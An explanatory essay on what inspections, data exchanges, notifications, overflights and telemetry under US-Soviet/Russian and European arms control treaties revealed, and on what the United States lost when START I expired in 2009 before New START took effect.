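# Lost inspections, data exchanges and overflights as a cost of leaving security treaties

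## What does a security treaty let one state see of another's forces?

Arms control treaties limit the weapons rival states may hold. Since the 1980s, most treaties between Washington and Moscow, and some that cover all of Europe, have also required the parties to show one another parts of their armed forces. Officers from one state inspect the other's missile bases, governments exchange lists of their tanks and bombers, and unarmed aircraft photograph airfields on routes the host has accepted. Access here means what a treaty lets one party see of another's forces in these ways.

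A state that leaves such a treaty may lose its view of the other side's forces. A common argument against leaving is therefore that the state will have to guess at forces it used to count. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, gives a milder version, warning that the end of information-sharing could lead both sides to plan for the worst case. The stronger claim is that the loss falls mainly on the state that leaves and is the main material cost of leaving.

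The record of six treaties helps answer this question. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, and its successor, New START (2010), capped long-range nuclear forces. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990) capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Treaty on Open Skies (1992) covered only observation flights. The answer also matters for proposed agreements on artificial intelligence that would rest on mutual transparency, in which each party shows the others its activities in return for seeing theirs.

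### Four kinds of access

Most of these arrangements start with a data exchange, a scheduled declaration of the numbers, types and locations of forces. According to NTI's *START I*, each party to that treaty listed all its long-range missiles and bombers, deployed or not, and supplied diagrams of the bases, factories and storage sites that served them. The parties exchanged the entire set again every six months. A declaration is only a claim, and Article XIII of the CFE Treaty, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, makes each state responsible for its own figures and provides that receiving them does not imply accepting them.

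Declarations also go out of date, so states keep them current with notifications, messages that each report a single change. These could be very detailed under the INF Treaty. Article IX, printed in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, required a party that moved a banned missile towards destruction to report the move within 48 hours of completing it, including the places and times of departure and arrival and the mode of transport. The party also had to announce the start of destruction at least 30 days ahead. These messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent communications link between the two governments.

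In an on-site inspection, one party's inspectors visit another's military site under treaty rules, mainly to check what the other side has declared. Article XI of New START, as given in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), states this purpose. At missile, submarine and air bases, inspectors could confirm how many missiles and bombers were present and how many warheads were on the deployed missiles, which is hard to determine by satellite. At other listed facilities, they could check weapons held in reserve, confirm that the other side had converted or destroyed the weapons it no longer counted, and revisit sites it said it had closed.

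Inspectors check only a sample of a state's forces. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, a maximum of 185. Sampling works because each side declares its missiles. An undeclared missile at an inspected base is evidence of a breach, and inspectors can find it without searching the whole country. The treaty also let each side keep a permanent watch on the gates of one factory. The American post was at Votkinsk, in the Udmurt republic, and the Soviet one was at Magna, Utah.

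An overflight is an agreed, unarmed observation flight over another party's territory, and it does not depend on the host having declared anything. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) sets out the procedure. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and, after arriving, submits a flight plan that may include any point on the host's territory. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, but the changes may not prevent observation of any place. The flight starts at least 24 hours after the plan is submitted, with the host's monitors on board. The treaty limits the cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that appear as one in the picture.

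Each party to Open Skies has an annual quota of flights it must accept, originally 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. It may fly no more missions than it must accept. Any party can also ask for copies of the images from any flight, even those it took no part in, so a state that leaves the treaty gives up access to these images as well as its own flights.

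A treaty can also let each side see telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test. START I banned its encryption and required the parties to exchange it. New START left the exchange to mutual agreement, with each side supplying as much as the other.

### What a state can see on its own

States watched each other's forces long before any treaty helped them. National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. The United States and Russia collect most of the information they need to check compliance this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*; from the 1980s, treaties added data exchanges, notifications and inspections. The INF Treaty was the first arms treaty between the two countries to include them, according to the Center for Arms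 Control and Non-Proliferation. The ABM Treaty had no such measures, but its Article XIII, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), set up a commission in which each side could offer information "on a voluntary basis". For everything else, the parties relied on their own sensors.

Treaties do protect those sensors, however. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party promises not to interfere with the other's NTM, which rules out jamming or blinding a satellite as it checks compliance, and not to use concealment that would defeat them. The INF, START and CFE treaties carried both promises forward in some form, but Open Skies contains neither. The promise on concealment has limits; New START, for instance, exempts cover and concealment at bases for intercontinental missiles, as well as shelters against the weather.

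The INF Treaty went further and obliged the parties to help each other's satellites. For up to three years after it took effect, either side could name one of the other's bases for road-mobile intercontinental missiles and request a display. Within six hours, the owner had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out on their launchers. The missiles had to stay in plain sight, where satellites could photograph them, until twelve hours after the request.

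A state that leaves a treaty keeps the satellites it uses as NTM, but loses the other side's promise not to interfere with them or hide anything from them, unless another treaty in force between the two repeats that promise. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon used this point against critics who found New START's verification too weak. He argued that shelving the treaty would improve nothing and would weaken the legal protection of monitoring satellites.

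### Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Withdrawal means leaving under a treaty's exit clause. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, the CFE Treaty 150 days and New START three months. All four required a state that invoked its "supreme interests" to describe the extraordinary events that had jeopardised them. Open Skies requires six months' notice but no reasons. A state's treaty duties continue until the notice period ends. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates the United States' notice under that treaty to 13 December 2001 and its exit to 13 June 2002.

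A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its duties but formally remains a party. New START has clauses on extension, expiry and withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia nevertheless declared a suspension in 2023. Suspension can take effect at once, and the other parties must then decide whether to keep giving access to a state that no longer gives any or to cut off its access in return. A state can also suspend a treaty first and withdraw later. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and announced its withdrawal in 2023 (Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*).

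Expiry is different in kind from withdrawal, because the treaty reaches its end date. START I ran for 15 years. New START ran for ten, with room for one extension of up to five, which the parties used. Washington and Moscow could also have prolonged START I but decided against it. An extension needed the consent of all the parties, though, and when the term ran out each of them lost its rights on the same day. The two START cases can therefore show what access was worth, but not what a state loses by deciding to leave.

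The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, according to *Open Skies*, an explainer by Masters for the Council on Foreign Relations, which counts it among the agreements that President Trump discarded.

| Treaty | Parties | Kinds of access | Date and manner of ending | Source for the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (1972) | United States; Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | None beyond protected NTM and voluntary information | United States withdrew, 13 June 2002 | Atomic Archive |
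| INF (1987) | United States; Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | Data exchange, notification; short-notice inspection and factory monitoring for the first 13 years | United States withdrew, 2019 | Masters |
| CFE (1990) | 22 original signatories from NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Data exchange, notification, on-site inspection | Russia suspended in 2007 and announced withdrawal in May 2023; NATO allies suspended from 7 December 2023 | Giveh and Kimball |
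| START I (1991) | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Data exchange, notification, on-site inspection, telemetry | Expired 5 December 2009 | NTI |
| Open Skies (1992) | United States, Russia and more than 30 others | Overflight, with images open to every party | United States withdrew in 2020, Russia in 2021 | Giveh and Kimball |
| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | Data exchange, notification, on-site inspection, telemetry by agreement | Russia suspended in February 2023; expired 5 February 2026 | NTI |

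### Three questions for each exit

"The leaver blinds itself" runs together several things that can come apart, and each exit needs three questions put to it.

A state that leaves a treaty loses only the access it still had on the day of exit. A right to inspect can expire while the treaty is still in force, and the other side may have stopped honouring its duties years before anyone left.

Who loses information when a state withdraws depends on the number of parties to the treaty. New START had two, and under Article XIV one state's withdrawal would have terminated the treaty, ending access for both. The CFE and Open Skies treaties had many parties and could continue without one of them. On paper, a state that leaves such a treaty loses the information it received through the treaty about every other member, while each remaining member loses only the information about the state that left.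 Equal rights also do not give each state equal information. When President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in 1989, he reasoned that the Soviets would learn little from flying over a country as open as the United States, but, as Masters quotes him, "We had much to learn about the Soviet Union."

A state with good satellites may lose little when it can no longer get photographs taken from aircraft. Some members of the Open Skies treaty have no satellites, and these photographs may be the only ones they have unless an ally shares its own or a company sells them something comparable. Other kinds of information, such as an inspector's count of warheads, may be impossible to replace.

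The last question also determines what counts as a cost. Material cost means the information lost plus the money and forces a state spends to make up for it. A government that buys another satellite spends money to recover some of the information. One that cannot buy a substitute may plan for the worst case, sizing its own forces against the largest force the other side might have, and the cost then includes the extra missiles or warheads. Damage to alliances or to a reputation for keeping agreements can easily be the greater harm, but it falls outside this definition, and the claim about blindness does not depend on it.

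## What can inspectors and data exchanges show that satellites cannot?

A long-range missile can carry several warheads under one nose cone. Russia's SS-27 Mod 2 can carry up to four, and its new heavy missile, the SS-29, up to ten, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Without a Treaty?* (2019) by CNA, a non-profit research organisation. With the cone in place, a missile with one warhead looks much the same from above as a missile with four.

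START I used a counting rule to avoid having to establish how many warheads each missile carried. If the two governments agreed that a type of missile could carry eight warheads, every deployed missile of that type counted as eight, whatever its actual load. Inspectors confirmed only that a missile did not exceed the maximum for its type, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, which gave both militaries more freedom in loading their missiles but required inspectors to look under the nose cone.

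### An inspection, step by step

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, ten at working bases and eight at the other listed facilities. *The Importance of the New START Treaty*, testimony to Congress by Vaddi (2019) of the Carnegie Endowment, describes how American teams inspected Russian bases for intercontinental missiles. The United States gave 32 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not say which base it would visit. The team of up to ten people had four hours after landing in Russia to name the base, so a government with something to hide would have had to hide it at every base at once.

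The escorts then reported how many of the base's missiles were there, since some Russian missiles travel on trucks. If fewer than half were present, the inspectors could pick another base, or fly home without using up one of their ten visits.

Russia then had an hour to impose a freeze, which stopped missiles and launchers from leaving the base and restricted work on warheads. The escorts had 24 hours to bring the team to the site, and without the freeze the base's crews could have removed warheads in that time. A satellite might photograph a convoy leaving, but not technicians working inside a building.

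When inspectors arrived, their hosts had to brief them on how many missiles and launchers were present and how many warheads sat on each deployed missile. The data exchanges every six months gave only a total for each base, so the list for individual missiles was new information. It also committed Russia to a figure for every missile before the inspectors chose one to check.

The inspectors could choose one deployed missile and one launcher that Russia had declared empty. If the missile was in a silo, they had to be sure that the escorts had driven them to the right one. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out how to check this with satellite navigation receivers, which the inspectors tested at the airport and sealed in a container. At the silo, an escort opened the container in front of them and took a reading, which they compared with the coordinates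 Russia had declared.

The Russians then opened the front of the missile. They could first cover each warhead to hide its design, and the inspectors could examine the covers beforehand to make sure they would not interfere with the count. If a covered object was a decoy or other equipment, the Russians could use a neutron detector to show that it was not nuclear. Only the hosts could take photographs. The inspectors left with a reliable warhead count but learned little about the weapon, which is probably why both militaries accepted the procedure.

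The last check was on the missile's identity. Every missile and bomber had a code of letters and numbers, which its owner applied and could never change. Inspectors read the code on the missile they had chosen and on every spare missile at the base, then compared the codes with the shared database. Finding a missile that was listed at another base would have been evidence of at least a missing notification. Senator Dianne Feinstein (2010), then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited these codes in her speech *New START Treaty* to argue that the United States could track Russian missiles throughout the life of the treaty.

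Both governments evidently thought the inspections were worth the effort, since they carried out all 252 that the treaty allowed in its first seven years.

### Where satellites fall short

American satellites can find missile silos without help, and submarines have to come into port, where satellites can see them. Vaddi says movements of large weapons are also fairly simple to watch from a distance. It is harder to sustain this monitoring over time.

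In 2015 President Putin said that Russia would add 40 intercontinental missiles to its forces that year. CNA uses his claim to compare monitoring with and without New START. Under the treaty, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before each missile left the factory, so the United States could have a satellite in position. Russia also had to report the missile's new base, whether crews had loaded it into a launcher, and the retirement of any older missile it replaced. Without these notifications, the United States would have to watch the factories continuously, follow each new missile to its destination, and monitor the bases and scrapping sites.

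The United States and Russia had exchanged more than 19,000 notifications by December 2019, according to Frank Klotz's *The Military Case for Extending the New START Agreement* (RAND Corporation, 2020). Much of their value came from saving satellite time. A satellite or analyst assigned to Russian missile bases is not available for North Korea, China or Iran. Suitably trained analysts are also scarce. CNA cites American officials who complained in 1995 and again in 2015 that the country was losing its specialists on Russian forces. Those who remain have spent decades working with treaty data.

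More satellites would not let analysts count the warheads on each missile. With good timing, satellites could follow the convoys that bring warheads to a missile, but a convoy may also be carrying decoys, and crews can load mobile and submarine missiles under cover. CNA expects that American analysts would notice if Russia added warheads to its missiles on a large scale, but they could only roughly estimate the number on each missile.

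Under CNA's proposed replacement for inspections, each country would choose one of the other's missiles several times a year. The owner would then take off the nose cone, cover the warheads and leave the missile in the open for a satellite to photograph. Satellite cameras are good enough for this, but the owner has to cooperate.

New weapons pose a similar problem. New START required each side to exhibit any new type of missile to the other's inspectors, who could measure it. American inspectors examined the SS-27 Mod 2 soon after the treaty took effect. In 2019 Russia showed them the Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres after a missile releases it.

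Nearly everyone who has written publicly about these losses wanted to keep the treaty. Even so, one supporter, the former American arms control negotiator Linton Brooks, judged in *The End of Arms Control?* (2020) that intelligence agencies could work out most of what the two sides exchanged if they did more collection and analysis. Only some of the information could not be obtained any other way. It is hard to tell from outside how much the agencies could recover and with how much effort, and CNA doubts that any unclassified study could give a full answer.

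### What ten missiles can prove about the rest

Inspectors counted the warheads on one missile per visit, and Russia had hundreds of missiles. Each count was still evidence about the other missiles, because Russia did not know which one the inspectors would choose.

Suppose a share *p* of the missiles carry undeclared warheads. If inspectors check *n* missiles at random, all of them will match their declarations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one missile in ten carries undeclared warheads, inspectors have about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile in ten checks and about an 88% chance in twenty.

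| Share of missiles with undeclared warheads | Chance of finding at least one in 10 checks | Chance of finding at least one in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 94% | more than 99% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any missile, that each pick is independent of the others, that the share of overloaded missiles stays the same and that nobody miscounts. Relaxing some of these assumptions barely changes the result. For example, if 30 of 300 missiles are overloaded and inspectors never open the same missile twice, their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in ten checks rises only from 65.1% to 65.7%.

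Other limits on inspections matter more. Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year, and fewer if they visited bomber bases, because those visits counted toward the ten base inspections allowed each year. Checking twenty missiles would have taken at least two years. A cheater could also wait for the inspectors to leave and then load extra warheads onto its missiles, since New START did not limit the warheads in storage. However, inspectors could use satellite images to help choose where to go, for example by visiting a base where satellites had photographed unusual traffic.

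The low chance of detection in the top row of the table applies to cheating on a very small scale. If 1% of 300 missiles, or three missiles, each secretly carried nine extra warheads, Russia would gain 27 warheads, less than 2% of its limit of 1,550. Sampling will probably miss cheating this small, but it is good at finding cheating large enough to change the balance of forces.

Critics of New START thought the sample too small. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that verification should become stricter as arsenals shrink, because each hidden weapon then counts for more, and complained that the treaty had done the opposite. START I had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that New START's inspections had to cover only 35 sites, compared with 70 under START I, and quoted Admiral Mullen's claim that each site would receive almost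 twice as many inspections. Dividing inspections by sites gives a smaller increase, from 0.40 visits per site each year to 0.51. The figure doubles only if each visit to a working base counts as two, because it combined tasks that START I had split between separate visits. Neither side's figures include the number of missiles that inspectors open, which matters more for catching extra warheads than the number of visits per site.

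### How a missing number becomes a cost

A state that doesn't know how many warheads a rival has must still plan its own forces. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a founding work of the field by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, explains how this can feed an arms race. Each side decides what to build by estimating what the other is building. Without reliable evidence, each may feel obliged to err on the safe side and assume the worst about the other's capabilities and intentions. What it builds in response gives the other side a reason to do the same. In a passage that CNA quotes, Schelling and Halperin suggested that "the arms race might be dampened if each side possessed better information".

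Even when intelligence analysts' estimate of a rival's forces is correct, a wide range gives planners good reason to prepare for the top of it, because building too small a force may lose a war, which is worse than wasting money on too large a one. General Kevin Chilton, then head of US Strategic Command, warned the Senate in 2010 that the United States would fall back on worst-case planning without New START.

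The United States has 400 deployed intercontinental missiles, each carrying one warhead but able to carry more. In CNA's example, Russia would have no direct evidence of how many warheads the missiles carried without inspections, and might assume more than 800. A Russian planner who wanted to match that force would add at least 400 warheads to counter American warheads that did not exist, and American planners would then have to worry about the added Russian warheads.

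The usual historical example is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. They had little direct evidence, and their estimates varied widely. Studies of the vulnerability of American forces relied on forecasts of more missiles than the Soviet Union later deployed.

The missile gap is good evidence that ignorance can inflate an estimate, but weaker evidence that inspections are valuable. A small circle of officials had seen intelligence from U-2 spy planes and were confident that the gap did not exist. They were reluctant to share it, so part of the ignorance came from secrecy within Washington and could have been corrected without inspectors. American sensors are also far better now, so losing inspectors today would not mean a return to the guesswork of 1958.

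Better information may not stop worst-case planning. A former Soviet adviser on strategic arms, quoted by CNA, recalled that the intelligence assessments reaching the leadership were slanted towards the maximum threat, and that Moscow always responded to the greatest capability its opponent might have. He also described a defence industry that constantly pushed for larger budgets. An accurate count of American warheads would have made those budgets harder to justify, but the industry would still have wanted them.

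### Estimates against declarations

Estimates made before the INF Treaty's data exchange turned out too low, whereas we would expect them to be too high if ignorance produces overestimates.

In November 1987, a few weeks before the signing, Soviet negotiators told the Americans that they would eliminate more than 2,900 warheads, compared with about 500 on the American side, a ratio of almost six to one. American officials had expected four to one, based on satellites and other intelligence on deployed missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* (1987). That ratio would have meant about 2,000 Soviet warheads, some 900 fewer than the Soviets declared.

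The two figures are not quite comparable because the Americans based their expectation on deployed missiles, while the Soviet total apparently included spares. American intelligence may therefore have counted the deployed missiles well and still have missed hundreds of warheads in storage. The declaration added the most information about spare missiles stored indoors, which satellites are worst at detecting. The episode supports the case for data exchanges, but not the theory that states without them always guess too high.

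The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, which accompanied the INF Treaty, recorded both sides' missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987. Three months later, the Americans also had an independent estimate to consider when the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) went into the background papers for a Senate hearing on the treaty. The SS-20 was the mobile Soviet missile that worried NATO most, and estimating how many had been built is one way to test whether a government has declared them all. Inspectors then watched the declared missiles being destroyed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and that the American team chief signed the inspection report alongside a Soviet colonel. His signature confirmed that the declared missiles had been destroyed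 but could not prove that there were no others.

No treaty counts Russia's shorter-range, or non-strategic, nuclear weapons, so they allow a different comparison. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed strategic warheads on 521 missiles and bombers. It has never made a comparable declaration for its non-strategic weapons, which include short-range missiles, bombs and weapons for use against ships, submarines and aircraft. When Feinstein described the whole Russian arsenal to the Senate in December 2010, she had to use an outside estimate from the Federation of American Scientists. The estimate was 9,000 warheads of all kinds, with thousands more waiting for dismantlement.

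The treaty explains only part of the difference in precision between a number given to the last warhead and a round figure with "thousands more" attached. Non-strategic weapons would be hard to count under any rules, partly because some of the missiles that carry them also come in conventional versions. The declared 1,537 is also less exact than it looks, since New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many bombs and cruise missiles it could carry.

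Russia has shown little interest in narrowing the uncertainty. According to Brooks, it rejected checks on a limit covering all warheads as too intrusive and gave no sign of accepting even a modest data exchange on shorter-range ones. Such an exchange might not have reassured the United States anyway. CNA finds that American officials worry less about whether Russia has sea-launched cruise missiles than about how it intends to use them, which inspections cannot establish.

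### Which side needed the access more

Russia can learn a good deal about American nuclear forces from public sources, including the Pentagon's detailed budget justifications, commanders' testimony to Congress, and independent analysts' studies of both. The Russian government publishes less, and in less detail. CNA and Brooks both conclude that, for this reason, the United States relied more on treaty access than Russia did.

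This is a sensible argument, though neither of them measured the difference. CNA examined how far intelligence could replace the lost treaty data only for the United States, because it judged that the United States depended on the data more than Russia did. For Russia, CNA relies on the amount of public information and on a remark by the US Director of National Intelligence, who called Russia the leading counterintelligence challenge. CNA infers from this that spying would make up for part of Russia's loss.

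An open society's public figures give its rivals something like a data exchange, but without inspections, a suspicious rival may not believe them. Under New START the United States disabled 56 launch tubes on its submarines, four on each of 14 boats, and converted 30 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia could have read about these changes in the press, but the treaty also let its officers examine the tubes and bombers. Moscow used what it learned to dispute whether the American methods were adequate.

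The United States could not reverse all these reductions in secret, because the work would be too large and too public. A partial reversal would be harder for Russia to judge. In a scenario described by CNA, Washington announces that it will return 48 submarine missiles to service and promises to keep only one warhead on each land-based missile. Russia could not independently confirm that promise, and CNA expects that Russia would probably assume the worst.

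## What did the United States lose when START expired in 2009?

START I expired on 5 December 2009, and New START did not take effect until 5 February 2011. In the fourteen months between, neither the United States nor Russia had any right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. This gap is the closest thing to an experiment on the value of access, because most of the access stopped on a single day and analysts could later check their estimates against Russia's first declaration under New START.

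### How the inspections lapsed

The two governments had years to prevent the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010) traces their talks back to September 2006. The Bush administration thought the United States no longer needed detailed treaties with Moscow and offered voluntary notifications and site visits instead. Russia wanted a binding treaty that also limited warheads, and a Russian official said Russian law would not allow the monitoring without a treaty.

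The United States and Russia could have extended START for five years, but neither wanted to keep it unchanged. Both found its procedures expensive, and its limits were starting to restrict new weapons. Russia had developed the RS-24, a mobile missile that it planned to deploy with three warheads, and START would have limited it to one. Some American officials wanted the option of putting conventional warheads on long-range missiles, but START counted those missiles toward its limits regardless of what they carried.

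The United States and Russia never signed an agreement to extend inspections after START expired, The Washington Times (2010) reported, although Presidents Obama and Medvedev had promised as the treaty ran out to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty". Most observers had expected at least some of the monitoring to continue. Even Senator Jon Kyl, the leading Republican sceptic of New START, was surprised, though he had met both negotiating teams in Geneva weeks before. In The Washington Post's *START expiration ends U.S. inspection of Russian nuclear bases* (2010), he recalled thinking that the two countries would go on "doing business as usual".

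### What stopped and what continued

Under START, American teams had visited Russian bases every few weeks to count warheads and measure missiles. Phil Smith, who had made about 20 of these visits, told The Washington Post that an inspector who noticed something unusual could ask for a closer look on the spot, which nobody can do with a satellite.

Russia had also sent about 1,500 notifications a year to a computer at the State Department. These reported movements of missiles and bombers and the destruction of launchers, and officials used them to keep the shared database up to date. After December 2009 Russia sent very few, though it still announced its test launches so that nobody would mistake one for an attack. Ned Williams, who ran the office that received the messages, said in August 2010 that "we have less and less visibility into their status of forces". Most officials that year predicted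 a loss, but Williams said one had already begun. However, his office passed the messages on to other agencies, so he may not have known how well analysts were coping without them.

The last American inspectors left the Votkinsk missile plant on 4 December 2009, closing a permanent post they had kept there since the INF Treaty. The plant made all of Russia's intercontinental missiles, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). Inspectors there could count mobile missiles as they left the factory, before they dispersed and became hard to count. Moscow objected that the arrangement had become one-sided, because its own inspectors had left the corresponding American plant in 2001, when the United States stopped making such missiles.

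Washington had already shown that it was willing to do without the monitoring post at the Votkinsk missile factory. In October 2008 the Bush administration proposed a short treaty that left the post out because the treaty would not have counted missiles. A Brookings Institution commentary published two days after START expired called the loss of Votkinsk "probably a soluble problem" and described telemetry as more important to Washington. American negotiators eventually gave up the post permanently and accepted 48 hours' notice of each missile leaving the factory.

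Press reports said Russia would deploy the RS-24 (SS-27 Mod 2), a new missile with several warheads, as soon as START expired. If Russia kept to that schedule, the missile entered service just as the United States lost its right to monitor the gate of the Votkinsk factory, where it was made, and to look under its nose cone. American inspectors could not examine it until New START took effect. This was probably the most important loss during the gap, because older missiles had already been inspected many times.

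The loss of telemetry was less clear-cut, because the United States could still listen to Russian missile tests, as it had listened to Soviet ones long before START. But without a treaty, Russia was free to encrypt the signals, jam the receivers, or record the data on board and collect it after the flight. The United States lost the exchanged tapes and a guarantee that it could understand the signals it intercepted.

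American satellites and radars, which had supplied most of the information under START, kept working. According to the Congressional Research Service, the inspections had mostly confirmed the satellites' findings and added detail to them. START's ban on interfering with satellites lapsed with the treaty, although the INF Treaty still contained one. Feinstein warned the Senate that Russia could try to block American satellites if New START failed, but she did not claim that it had done so since START expired.

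| Kind of access | Under START I | During the gap | Under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Up to 28 a year | None | Up to 18 a year |
| Post at Votkinsk | Permanent | Closed | Not restored; 48 hours' notice of each missile |
| Telemetry | Nearly all tests, unencrypted, with tapes exchanged | No duty to share | Up to five tests a year, by agreement |
| Notifications from Russia | About 1,500 a year | Test launches and little else | Restored |
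| Data exchange | Every six months | None | Every six months |
| National technical means | Protected by the treaty | Continued without START's protection | Protected by the treaty |

### What officials said during the ratification fight

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and the administration then needed 67 votes in the Senate. Most public statements about the gap come from the campaign to win those votes.

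On 16 June 2010, General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Military Leaders and Bipartisan National Security Officials Overwhelmingly Support New START* (2010). Five weeks later, he told the Armed Services Committee that the United States would "rapidly lose some of our insight" (Chilton, *Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton*, 2010). The second statement is more believable, because satellites were still working. It also suggests that what inspectors had learned under START was still useful, since Chilton was describing a future loss of insight more than seven months after the last inspection.

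James Miller, a senior Pentagon policy official, testified beside him on 20 July that the United States was now relying "solely" on national technical means, according to the transcript in U.S. Strategic Command's *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee* (2010). He warned that without the treaty, the military would have to plan for the worst case, which would be expensive and might be destabilising. Six days earlier, seven former commanders of American nuclear forces had written to the Senate that satellites could not confirm how many warheads were on a given Russian missile.

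Franklin Miller, who had worked on arms control for more than two decades and advised President George W. Bush, explained why the loss might do more harm than it should have. He told The Washington Post that "one of our dirty little secrets" was that the United States had moved much of its intelligence capacity away from Russia after the Berlin Wall fell and had relied to some degree on inspectors instead. If he was right, START saved the United States money for fifteen years but also made it more dependent on the treaty. A state that has just lost its inspectors may need years to rebuild the other ways of watching its rival that a state that never had inspectors would already have.

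That rebuilding would have taken satellites away from other work. In November 2010, Eli Lake reported in The Washington Times that intelligence agencies were telling Congress they would have to point more satellites at Russia without a treaty. Those satellites could otherwise have supported the military by watching places such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Ploughshares Fund's *New START's Importance for the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2010) reproduces part of the story, including an intelligence official's remark that inspections would "allow us to focus our resources on other targets". Chilton had made the same point in July, without naming any countries.

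This is the most concrete cost anyone put forward, and it would have mattered to a country fighting two wars. But the agencies were describing what they would need to do if the treaty failed. Lake's story does not establish that they had moved any satellites in the eleven months since START expired.

### What the intelligence estimate can tell us

The most authoritative document from this period, a National Intelligence Estimate on how well the intelligence agencies could monitor New START, is still secret. The agencies completed this formal joint judgement in June 2010. The Senate Intelligence Committee received it on 30 June, held a hearing in July and sent the agencies more than 70 written questions.

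Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said on 15 December that the United States had "essentially gone black" on the monitoring that START allowed and had less insight into any new Russian weapons. She had read the estimate and spoken to three directors of national intelligence, and she concluded that the agencies could monitor the new treaty effectively. She said they would also learn more about Russian forces than they needed to check compliance, but that she could not give specifics.

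The committee's vice chairman, Senator Bond, had access to the same intelligence and opposed the treaty. In a speech on 18 November, he said he had no doubt that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads. He accepted that it would be able to monitor Russia better with the treaty than without it, but he thought the benefit in some important respects "could be insignificant or only modest". He referred his colleagues to a classified paper for the details.

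The two senators agreed that access helped but disagreed about how much. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a reporter on 16 November, after a hearing on security clearances, that from an intelligence perspective only, "We're better off with it", according to AFP's *Top US senator doubts START treaty approval in 2010* (2010). Bond could have said the same and still voted no, so Clapper's remark does not settle the disagreement. The estimate may not settle it either, because the agencies were assessing how well they could monitor a future treaty, not how much they had lost since December.

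Nearly everyone who warned about the gap that year also wanted the Senate to approve New START, so evidence from before that fight is more useful. Some of it comes from Paula DeSutter, who opposed the treaty and was the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification from 2002 to 2009. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) recalls that during the Bush administration she wanted to keep START's telemetry rules but exempt missile defence tests. The intelligence agencies fought the exemption for months because they were afraid of losing too much data.

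The agencies seem to have taken a similar view of START's other monitoring measures. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, intelligence officials argued during the same period that they needed these measures to judge confidently whether Russia was complying with the 2002 Moscow Treaty. That treaty limited deployed warheads but had no verification rules of its own. Other American officials, however, thought the United States needed to understand only the general trends in Russian forces and that the inspections cost too much for what they revealed.

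### What New START did not restore

DeSutter's main complaint was that New START was "much less verifiable" than START. If that is true, the United States regained only part of what it lost when START expired, and its losses went beyond the fourteen months without inspections.

Her strongest argument was about telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Analysts can use it to work out how much weight the missile can carry, and therefore how many warheads. New START required each country to share data from at most five tests a year, and the country doing the testing could choose which ones. Senator Joseph Lieberman pointed out at the July hearing that Russia was expected to test ten or twelve missiles a year and would probably share data only on its older systems.

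James Miller replied that the new counting rule had made telemetry unnecessary for checking compliance. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so a test with more than that number would have revealed a violation. New START counted the warheads actually loaded, and a flight test cannot show how many are on the missiles at a base. Miller said inspectors had to look "under the hood" for that. Unsatisfied, Lieberman asked why the negotiators had kept even five exchanges if nobody needed them. He was told that they improved transparency.

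Miller was right that telemetry cannot reveal how many warheads a missile carries now, but as DeSutter argued, it does show how many Russia could add later. American planners who worry about such additions need that information, and New START provided less of it than START had.

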